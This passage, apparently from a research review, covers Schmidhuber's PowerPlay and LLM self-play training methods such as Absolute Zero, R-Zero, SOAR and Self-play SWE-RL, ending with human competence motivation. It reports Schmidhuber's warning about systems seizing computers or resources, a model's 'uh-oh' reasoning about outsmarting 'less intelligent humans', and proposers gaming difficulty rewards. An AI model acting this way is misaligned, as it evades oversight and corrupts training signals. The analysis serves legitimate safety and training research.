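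The skills may also fail to help with tasks that users give the solver. A user can copy the solver, drop the requirement that it remember its own tasks, and train the copy on something useful. This may be much faster than starting from nothing if the solver contains code it can reuse for the new task. However, Schmidhuber notes that one can always design tasks that gain nothing from the solver's earlier play, and that the play may even slow the search for a solution. The robot arm that did worse after long pretraining than with none is an example of such harm with a different method.

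### A warning about letting it loose

In the paper's final section, "Words of Caution", Schmidhuber advises against running a general version of PowerPlay uncontrolled on a network of computers, especially if it could control physical devices or acquire more computing power. Unlike ordinary computer viruses, such systems would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, "only driven by a desire to increase their general problem-solving capacity". He compares this to people seeking more power once they have met their basic needs, and adds that such curiosity may conflict with human intentions or destroy the systems themselves.

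Part of this follows from the loop alone, because PowerPlay never reaches a point where it has learned enough, and its test for a new task does not depend on what people want. Both were also true of the network with the photograph, but that network was harmless because it could only move a window.

PowerPlay's acceptance rule never changes, and the system keeps an exact list of what it has learned, but it is hard to predict from that list what it will learn next. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that people may find it difficult to interpret the changes in the network. Later work on safety raises the same problem for open-ended systems in general. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can control the creativity of such systems predictably, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance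 that worked at an early stage may stop working later. Schmidhuber suggests steering PowerPlay by regularly adding tasks from outside. The list would preserve what the solver learned from those tasks, but only for the situations it records, so a solver that has learned to ask permission before using one computer might not ask before using another.

To acquire resources, the system needs, as well as the loop, programs that can reach other machines and a set of tasks in which doing so counts as progress. Schmidhuber's general version could meet the second condition fairly easily. It measures time limits with a physical clock if its programs can obtain extra processors, so using a second processor to halve the time for an old task would count as solving a new one, just as better code would. Extra storage would also delay the point at which the solver's memory fills up.

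Even so, a greedy system would take over a computer only if this were the quickest improvement it could find, not because of what it could do with the computer later. This makes the comparison with people who seek power rather loose. One extension of PowerPlay raises the probability of programs similar to those that have succeeded, so a strategy found by chance could become a habit. Failed attempts also matter, because the search can undo a rejected program's changes to the system's own memory but not what the program did to the outside world.

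The search would also have to be far stronger than the one in the experiments, which changed a few weights at random. The general version searches through programs, which would be impractically slow for the same reason as in the Gödel machine. Reusing earlier code can shorten the search, but finding from scratch a program that breaks into other computers was well out of reach in 2012.

This part of the warning has become less remote. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, points out that older self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, and that language models greatly narrow this search. A language model can write a working program of several hundred lines in one attempt, and systems such as *Absolute Zero* (2025), which cites PowerPlay, use one to invent the tasks as well.

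A stronger solver could also take over part of the search. In PowerPlay the solver receives no reward for improving and does not decide what to learn next, because the outer loop handles both. But Schmidhuber proposes describing the loop's next goal to a sufficiently general solver, as if it were an outside task, and letting the solver suggest both the new task and the change to itself. The outer loop would still check the suggestion against its fixed rule. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), which compares open-ended systems including PowerPlay, finds no current system that clearly invents both its own concepts and its own standards for judging them.

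## Language models that set their own problems: Absolute Zero

In PowerPlay, an outer search invents the tasks, and the solver gets no reward for inventing them. In 2017, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained an agent by asymmetric self-play, in which one copy, Alice, does something in a simulated world and another copy, Bob, must undo or repeat it. Alice gets more reward the longer Bob takes compared with her, so she does best by choosing tasks she can finish much faster than he can.

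Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) brought this idea to language models in *Absolute Zero*. The Absolute Zero Reasoner is a single language model that writes programming puzzles and then solves them. After its initial training on text, it learns from no questions or answers written by people. The researchers gave it one program to start from, which returns its input, but report that the model could have started without it.

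### One model in two roles

Every puzzle is built from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver is given part of this and has to supply the rest. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 turns the input 3 into the output 7. In a deduction puzzle, the solver is given the program and the 3 and has to predict the 7. In an abduction puzzle, it is given the program and the 7 and has to find an input that produces 7. In an induction puzzle, it is given several input-output pairs and a short description, and has to write the program.

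The model proposes a deduction or abduction puzzle by reading six earlier ones and writing a new program with an input. The system runs the program in Python and rejects the puzzle if the program fails, returns nothing, gives different outputs on two runs, or uses a banned module, such as those for random numbers or for starting other programs. For induction, the model writes ten inputs for an existing program and a message about the program. The solver sees half of the resulting input-output pairs and must write a program that also works on the hidden half.

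Python also checks the answers, so whether an answer counts as correct doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. In an abduction puzzle, Python runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the right output.

Training then updates one set of weights with the rewards from both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of puzzle (six averages in all), so that a role with generally higher rewards does not dominate.

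### A reward for difficulty

Ideally, the proposer would earn reward for how much the model improves by practising a puzzle. SEAL measures something close to this by training a copy of the model each time, which is slow, and SOAR rewards its teacher for a student's measured progress. The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses a cheaper substitute. The solver attempts the puzzle eight times, and if r is its success rate, the proposer receives

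0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

One success in eight earns the proposer 0.875, four earn it 0.5, and seven earn it 0.125.

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzle that the solver can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues write that puzzles of moderate difficulty earn the most. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also describes this reward as peaking near a success rate of zero.

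Chance brings the formula closer to the description. If the solver has a probability p of solving a puzzle on any one attempt, it fails all eight times with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer's average reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

About a third of the time, all attempts at a puzzle with p = 1/8 fail, so the average reward is only 0.53. The average reward is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. With 100 attempts per puzzle, it would instead be highest when p is about 0.05, and the proposer would do best with nearly impossible puzzles.

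Like the learnability score p(1 − p), this reward can also favour puzzles on which practice is useless. For example, the proposer could write a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the result is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The solver would be right a quarter of the time, which would give the proposer almost the highest average reward available. Absolute Zero bans Python's standard hashing tools, which would be the easiest way to write such a program, but a model could write its own scrambler.

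### From code puzzles to mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. The models in this table are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, except for one Llama model from Meta. The overall score is the average of the programming and mathematics scores.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain |
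|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen general, 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

Larger coder models gained more. The two 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only code puzzles. This is fairly strong evidence of capability beyond the practised task, because the test came from another subject, whereas the robots in the earlier experiments were tested on new goals of a familiar kind.

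Some of the comparisons overstate the method's advantage. Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of only 0.65 points in mathematics for six models that others had trained on human-written code problems. But four of the six started from a version of Qwen that had been trained to follow instructions and already scored 37.0, so they had less to gain. The two that started from the same coder model as the Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-play still produced a much larger gain, 15.2 points.

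Ordinary instruction training had brought a Qwen model of the same size to 37.0, nearly the level that self-play reached, so much of the gain may consist of learning to reason step by step and give a clear answer. The gain also depends heavily on the starting model. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Absolute Zero added about 4 points in mathematics to two newer Qwen models and less than 1 point to two models derived from Llama.

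Rewarding the proposer added surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general 7-billion-parameter model only to solve problems, and merely prompted it to propose them, its overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system and 39.8 before training. About four fifths of the gain therefore did not depend on rewarding the model for setting good problems. The prompt may partly explain this, because it already asked for original problems that demand long reasoning and described them as an I.Q. test. Removing earlier problems from the prompt had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8, probably because the new problems became less varied.

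### The "uh-oh moment"

During training, the Llama model sometimes produced disturbing reasoning. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, a plan for a new puzzle called for an absurdly convoluted function, with the aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

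The passage is less mysterious in context, because the model was supposed to try to outsmart the solver. The prompt had asked for a puzzle that would test someone's intelligence, and the proposer gets more reward when the solver fails more often. The sentence described a Python function, and the model took no action against anyone. Zhao and colleagues mention several such cases but do not say how common they were, or whether the Llama model would have written the same things before training. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the reward or the prompt produced this language.

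The example does show a weakness in the training. Python is used to check only the puzzle, not the reasoning behind it, so training also reinforces hostile reasoning that leads to a good puzzle. Because the model uses the same weights to set and answer problems, a habit learned while setting them could carry over to answering them.

### Two other ways to reward the problem setter

R-Zero trains two separate copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions in words and a solver that answers them. No program can check these answers, so the system has the solver answer each question ten times and treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger receives

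1 − 2 |p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. This reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

After three rounds, a Qwen model with four billion parameters had gained about 6.5 points in mathematics. It also improved on tests of general reasoning, again without practising them. Without the penalty for similar questions, it scored 3.3 points lower. But as the questions got harder, the model's most common answer was right less often. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and it rated that answer correct for 79% of the questions in the first round and 63% in the third.

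*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both challenger and solver, for instructions of any kind. A separate reward model scores the solver's answers, and the challenger receives the negative of the average score, so its reward does not discourage impossible requests. After 1,000 rounds, the challenger generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. In PAIRED, the protagonist learned little from mazes built under a similar reward.

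The table below compares the three rewards, assuming each of eight answers is either right or wrong. For R-Zero, an answer counts as right if it agrees with the most common answer, so at least one is always right. The table leaves out R-Zero's penalty for repetition.

| Right answers out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Language Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
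| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In some of Kuba and colleagues' runs, play degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python, even when this didn't help, because that model scored such answers highly. The researchers then had the original model grade each exchange for clarity and usefulness, and added the grade to both players' rewards. The trained model's answers beat those of the original model 40.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for the original against itself (the rest were ties or losses). Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, gave almost the same result, 40.9%.

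The exact shape of the reward may not matter much. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) gave the Absolute Zero Reasoner a reward that peaks at a success rate of one half, like R-Zero's, and its accuracy fell by 2%. In R-Zero, training the challenger accounted for about two thirds of the gain in mathematics with a four-billion-parameter model but only a third with an eight-billion-parameter one.

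Other researchers have since extended self-play to games, software agents and, in *LongZero* (2026), reasoning about long documents. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a third role writes code that draws pictures, and the solver answers questions about them. However, performance often stalls or gets worse in long runs.

### New ability or better use of old ability

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may more reliably solve problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For example, a model that solves each of 100 problems in a tenth of its attempts has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of almost 100%. If training leaves it always solving 60 of the problems and never solving the other 40, its pass@1 rises to 60%, but its pass@64 falls to 60%.

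Chae and colleagues ran this test on versions of the Absolute Zero Reasoner with three and seven billion parameters, using programming problems and competition mathematics. The trained models did better than the original models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play may not have reduced the range of problems the models could solve, but there was no sign that it had expanded it. The models' outputs also became less varied during training, as one would expect if self-play was concentrating them on solutions the models could already produce.

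The same paper argues that this limit is built in, because training can reinforce only the solutions that a model produces. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so few solutions are strictly impossible, but one that would turn up once in a billion attempts is very unlikely to appear during training and be reinforced.

Training can overcome this if a hard problem is made of easier parts. Suppose a solution needs three steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If it practises each step separately until it succeeds 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem 73% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this view with theory and experiments, and concludes that reinforcement learning can build chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. A proposer that starts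 with easy puzzles and moves on to harder ones could supply this practice, and Chae and colleagues found that the proposer's puzzles did become harder over time.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can learn from problems it wrote itself because many tasks are easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A model can therefore set a problem in the easy direction and practise the hard one. On this account, the practice adds no new information to what the weights already hold, but it makes some of that information usable. The Absolute Zero Reasoner does get a little information from outside, because Python runs its programs and returns the results.

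Most later tests concern models trained on questions written by people, and they mostly favour better use of old ability:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training. The original model solved every one of them within 64 attempts. The paper also found a modest real gain in reasoning after longer training.
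- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success on a single attempt by 2.1 points, but with 64 attempts the original model solved more of the problems.
- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finishes eight attempts and gets them all wrong, and finds that such gains are rare. This is a generous test, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time.

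The largest experiment, *Ring-Zero* (2026), provides some evidence for the opposite view. It trained a trillion-parameter model and describes an early discovery phase, which widened the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a long sharpening phase. The self-play studies used small models and may therefore understate what the method could do at that scale. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved.

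Practice on code most likely brought out mathematical ability that the Absolute Zero Reasoner models had picked up from their original training text. That would explain why the gains depended so heavily on the starting model. The transfer is still useful to someone who uses the model, because after self-play it more often solved mathematics problems on the first attempt, even though none of its puzzles had been chosen to teach mathematics. An ability that shows up once in 64 attempts is of little use unless someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

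## What long self-play runs do to the problem setter

Most of the self-play results so far came from fairly short runs. R-Zero, for example, ran for three rounds. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods, including R-Zero and Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds each. All six improved, levelled off and then got worse. A four-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero solved 43.0% of held-out mathematics problems per attempt after round 4, but 28.9% after round 15. The share it could solve at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model had lost solutions to some problems as well as becoming less consistent.

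A reward for learning progress would have dropped to zero or below when the solver stopped improving, but a reward for difficulty can stay high on hard problems that teach the solver nothing. Suppose the solver gets two of eight answers right on the problems of round 4, and two of eight on the new problems of round 15. An Absolute Zero proposer earns 0.75 both times, whether the solver has become better or worse in between.

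Wang and colleagues looked in the problems for a sign that accuracy would soon stop rising. They trained a small language model on the text of one round and measured how much worse it predicted the text of the next. This measure of new material fell to a low level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping each run once the measure had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. Stopping early only preserves what a model has already learned. Adding outside problems after the stop improved their own method by another 2.1 points in mathematics.

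### Theorems full of "or"

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines what a proposer writes during a long run. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, starting from a prover with seven billion parameters. For each target the solver had not yet proved, a proposer read it and wrote an easier, related statement. The solver made eight attempts at every target and every new statement.

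As in Absolute Zero, the proposer's difficulty reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver never solved the statement. The only change was that the easiest 30% of each batch also earned zero.

With this reward alone, the proposer drifted towards convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a conclusion joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Using "or" is probably an easy way to make a statement hard without making it false. "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so a proposer can hide one provable part among several complicated ones, and the solver has to find it. The solver got more usable practice problems than before, but they helped it less with the targets.

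Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a third copy of the starting model, which scores each new statement. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1. The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0, and it is always 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. Suppose the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts, which gives a difficulty reward of 0.75. If the statement has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions, the guide gives it 7 and the proposer earns 5.25. If the same statement had a conclusion made of many unrelated "or" clauses, the proposer would earn nothing. With a sum instead of a product, difficulty could have made up for the clutter.

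Proposers trained with the guide kept writing statements similar to the targets in length and simplicity. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the cumulative share of targets solved and estimated that guided self-play would level off 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. After 6.3 million generated answers, the model trained with guided self-play had solved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had an advantage, because it had trained on these targets and made more than a thousand attempts at each.

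Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the targets in 4 million answers. Guided self-play solved almost 10% of these in 8 million answers. A second run of ordinary training would probably have solved a few by luck, but the self-play run made steady progress on them from the beginning.

Showing the proposer the unsolved targets contributed more to the gain than the guide did. Removing the guide lowered the estimated ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%, not much more than the 1.1 points by which such estimates vary. A proposer with neither the targets nor the guide still wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

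The difficulty reward helped when the problems were already aimed at targets, but was useless otherwise. A proposer that saw the targets but never trained soon ran out of useful problems, because the solver mastered everything it tended to write. A proposer that saw the same targets and trained only for difficulty did better, despite its frequent use of "or".

The solver can also cause self-play to stall. With a different training algorithm, the solver's attempts at each statement became almost identical, so it proved most statements either in all eight attempts or in none. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

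### A filter on the problems

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused too much on rewards and too little on which problems enter training. In their main experiment, a model wrote and solved output-prediction puzzles like those in Absolute Zero. The filter was also similar, accepting a Python program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

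They combined this filter with several rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers to the same problem, right or wrong. The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often, and failure meant disagreeing either with Python's output or with the output the proposer had claimed. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14.

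| Proposer's answer key | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's output | Matching Python | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Python's output | Agreeing with itself | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Proposer's claim | Matching Python | not tested | 0.006 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreeing with itself | 0.67 | 0.007 |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learns to give the same answer 16 times, which earns the full reward even if the answer is wrong. Within about 200 steps, these solvers almost always agreed with themselves but were almost never right. With the filter, agreement was a reliable enough sign of correctness, presumably because the most common answer to a clear question is often correct.

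Solvers rewarded for matching Python's output failed for another reason. There was often no single right answer to learn, because the unfiltered proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. Accuracy was about 0.53 before training. Without a filter, it fell to 0.38 and 0.18 for solvers rewarded for agreement but stayed close to the starting level, at 0.50 and 0.58, for solvers rewarded for the true value. This narrows the paper's main claim, because rewarding the true value can prevent collapse without a filter if the language rules out ambiguous problems, although the solvers still learned little.

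Surprisingly, among the unfiltered runs with a solver rewarded for agreement, accuracy collapsed sooner when the proposer's problems were scored against Python than when they were scored against its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that a proposer checked against the truth writes cleaner programs, on which a solver can reach agreement more quickly. Since the solver is rewarded only for agreement, it sooner reaches the point where truth no longer matters. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter also admits only clean programs, and a run with the same two rewards and the filter reached 0.67.

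### When the filter leaks

To find out how strict the filter must be, Pu and colleagues let through a fraction of the programs that failed the check. They used the rewards that depend least on Python, in which the proposer supplies its own answer key and the solver is rewarded for matching it.

As more bad programs got through, the problem showed up in training well before it showed up in tests. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%.

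When 40% of the bad programs got through, the model lost the skill it was practising, but its average score across several kinds of coding problem was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A developer who watched only that average would have seen a small improvement. The average fell below its starting value only when 70% of the bad programs got through.

Loosening the filter later didn't help either. One run kept the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of bad programs. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. The run that admitted 5% from the start did much better than this, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

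The strict filter prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. In the run with the best rewards, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems arrived. It then learned more slowly until about step 440 while it reused old ones, and hardly at all after that. Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems qualified for the training pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of new problems of suitable difficulty, not to the filter's strictness, and suggest occasionally adding fresh problems from outside.

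### Paying a teacher for measured progress

SOAR measures learning directly and rewards that instead of difficulty. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model with three billion parameters, one as the teacher and one as the student. They collected competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. For MATH, a standard set of competition problems, this left 359 for training and 360 for the final test.

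The method has one training loop inside another. In the outer loop, the teacher writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. In the inner loop, students train on each set for ten short steps and then attempt 64 of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for a set is

accuracy of the trained student − accuracy of the starting student

averaged over four students to reduce noise. Training then makes the teacher more likely to write sets like those that helped most. The teacher never sees the hard problems, only this number.

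After each trial, the student returns to its earlier state, so the teacher can't earn reward by making it forget and relearn. Once the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01 (less than one extra problem in 64), a student trained on the best set of questions becomes the new starting student. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion. The teacher's reward then drops, because questions that helped the old student may not help the new one, and the teacher has to find others. If a proposer is rewarded for difficulty instead, its reward doesn't drop when its problems stop being useful.

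The questions that led to promotions also helped new students. On the MATH test problems, students trained on both these questions and the hard problems solved 1.7% per attempt, compared with 0.5% for students trained on the hard problems alone. The paper describes this as a fourfold gain, though the rounded figures give a factor of 3.4. That is about six of the 360 problems instead of two. With 32 attempts, the share solved rose from 9.6% to 18.9%. Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem in ordinary training raised it only to 12.4%.

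These problems were very hard for the model but not impossible. The untrained model solved 7.5% of them within 32 attempts because, as Sundaram and colleagues explain, it could fail a solvable problem 128 times by bad luck. A model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts has about a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts and about an 8% chance of solving it within 32. SOAR may therefore have made rare solutions more common without creating new ones.

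For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with a difficulty reward like Absolute Zero's. The teachers' rewards rose smoothly, but their questions became much more alike. On a scale that estimates the number of distinct ideas in 128 questions, the untrained model scored 34.9, SOAR's teachers scored 32.0 and 34.7, and the teachers rewarded for difficulty scored 10.8. Students of one of these three teachers made little or no progress on any of the three problem sets. On average, students of the difficulty-rewarded teachers solved 14.1% of the MATH problems within 32 attempts, more than models trained only on the hard problems but fewer than SOAR's students.

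About 55% of the difficulty-rewarded teachers' questions came with a correct answer, compared with 33% of the questions that led to promotions in SOAR. Yet students apparently learned more from varied, sensible questions with wrong answers than from repetitive questions with right ones. That is hard to reconcile with the collapse of the unfiltered Python solvers, but SOAR's students trained briefly on at most a few hundred such questions, and the teacher received no reward for sets that didn't help.

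The SOAR runs were too short to show whether progress would continue. No run had more than four promotions within its limit of 200 rounds, so no promoted student had trained on more than 256 of the teacher's questions. The computation required is a serious obstacle to longer runs. A full run can involve 3,200 short student trainings, and each run used 32 high-end graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours.

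The teacher also became no better at solving the hard problems itself. Rewarding it for the student models' progress on those problems improved its teaching and the students' ability to solve them.

### Breaking real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave one 32-billion-parameter model two jobs in real software projects. As proposer, it works out how to run a project's tests, introduces a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. As solver, it sees what was removed from the tests and has to repair the code. Some failed repairs become new, more complicated bugs.

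A series of checks rejects a bug unless it causes tests that previously passed to fail and every changed file contributes to the failure. The proposer receives −1 for a rejected bug and −0.8 for a valid one that the solver always or never fixes. For any other valid bug, it receives 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solver's success rate. This formula is a steeper version of Absolute Zero's reward.

The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than a model trained on the same projects with bug descriptions and tests prepared by people. Its skill carried over to the benchmarks' ordinary-language problem descriptions, a format it had not practised.

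The difficulty reward contributed little to this. When Wei and colleagues gave the proposer +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the model did almost as well. They suspect that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn what made a bug hard. Instructions had a clearer effect. When asked only to introduce a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. It learned more when told to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

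A model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that also kept inventing new ones, and a model that only invented bugs got worse at repairing them.

### Predicting which problems will be learnable

Measuring difficulty is slow when a single attempt at a software problem takes tens of minutes. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replaced these attempts with a probe, a small classifier applied to a language model's internal activity as it processes a problem. They trained the probe on past results to predict whether a given solver would succeed in one to three of eight attempts. The proposer's reward for each valid problem was the probe's score.

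For coding puzzles and a solver with three billion parameters, the share of problems in this range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. Using real attempts as the reward raised it only to 14.0% and needed more than twice as many attempts. But about 74% of the new puzzles were about sorting, up from 32%. Scoring each puzzle by the lower of two probes' predictions reduced the sorting share only to 69%, and the share in the right range fell to 17.3%.

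The probe was right only about 65% of the time on a balanced test where guessing would score 50%, so the proposer may have partly learned which puzzles the probe scored highly. Because the solver never trained on the puzzles, the experiment shows that a proposer can learn to write more problems of a chosen difficulty, but not that training on them would make a solver more capable. Wolf and colleagues also note that which problems were useful would keep changing as a solver trained, while their probe stayed fixed.

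### What the remedies bring back

A difficulty reward can drive real improvement for a while, especially if the problems already point towards something useful. In long runs it increasingly produces the appearance of improvement, such as elaborate theorems or a rising reward for ever more similar questions. Each remedy adds information that the proposer and solver cannot supply by judging each other:

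| Remedy | What comes from outside |
|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues' guide | Unsolved theorems, the Lean checker and a scoring guide written by people |
| Pu and colleagues' filter | Python's results on two runs of each program |
| SOAR | Hard problems with known answers |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Real software projects and their tests |
| Wolf and colleagues' probe | Earlier records of a solver's successes and failures |

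These substitutes for measured progress vary in quality. Python can establish that a problem has a definite answer, but not that it is worth solving. The guide does judge worth, using standards that Bailey and colleagues refined by reading the proposer's output and marking down the flaws they found. They expect a fixed guide to be too limited for the hardest problems, because what counts as a useful stepping stone will change as the solver improves. Only SOAR checks whether practice has helped, and it can do so only on problems whose answers are already known.

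The improvement can still extend to other problems. Sundaram and colleagues took questions that had earned a teacher reward on one competition set, HARP, and used them to train students for another, OlympiadBench. The share of OlympiadBench problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 6.9% to 12.0%, although neither the teacher's reward nor its promotions had depended on OlympiadBench problems.

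## Human motivation to master skills

### Curiosity without hunger

In the 1940s, the leading theory of motivation hardly allowed for the kind of curiosity that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner later built into robots. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all behaviour serves a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or drives that an animal has learned by association with them. On this theory, a child plays with blocks because the child has learned to associate playing with food or comfort.

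Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report that monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward, that hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and that rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. A learned association between exploring and rewards such as food explains this behavior poorly. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. A learned reward also loses its appeal unless it keeps predicting the original reward, whereas the chance to explore stays appealing without continued pairing with another reward.

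White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, argued that animals and people seek competence for its own sake. Şimşek, in *Intrinsically Motivated RL*, defines White's "competence" as an organism's capacity to deal effectively with its environment. White called the urge behind it effectance. Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts this idea with psychoanalysis, which then emphasised sex and aggression. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find a forerunner in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 about the "pleasure of being a cause".

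Self-determination theory holds that people have three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (connection with other people). Deci and Ryan (2000) argue that a full explanation of why people pursue goals, and of how they develop and thrive, must include these needs. But if the only evidence that someone has a need for competence is that they practise, the need is just a label for the practice and does not explain it. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* objects to treating needs and motives as black boxes in this way.

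### Four things called competence

Lintunen and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "competence" and give a reward formula for each. A violinist might enjoy making a sound at all (effectance), using a skill she has (skill use), playing a piece well (task performance), or noticing that she plays better than last month or can play something new (capacity growth).

Once a violinist has perfected a piece, she has to move on if she wants to notice growth, but not if she only wants to play well. Rewards for progress and success differ in the same way. Whether effectance, the motivation to have an effect on one's surroundings, would also push her to move on depends on whether novelty counts. In one formula that Lintunen and colleagues match to effectance, an agent's reward is the size of the change it causes, divided by the square root of the number of times it has reached the resulting state.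 The hundredth identical note would then bring a tenth of the reward of the first. White's original idea of effectance included novelty as a condition, but recent versions of self-determination theory do not.

Learning progress fits three of the four meanings, at least in part. It can indicate a good opportunity to use a skill, help identify tasks at a suitable level, and measure growth directly. It does not fit the fourth, the simple pleasure of doing something well. A questionnaire about whether people felt competent therefore cannot show that they were following progress. Showing this requires an experiment that records both how well people do and how fast they improve.

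### Learning what monsters eat

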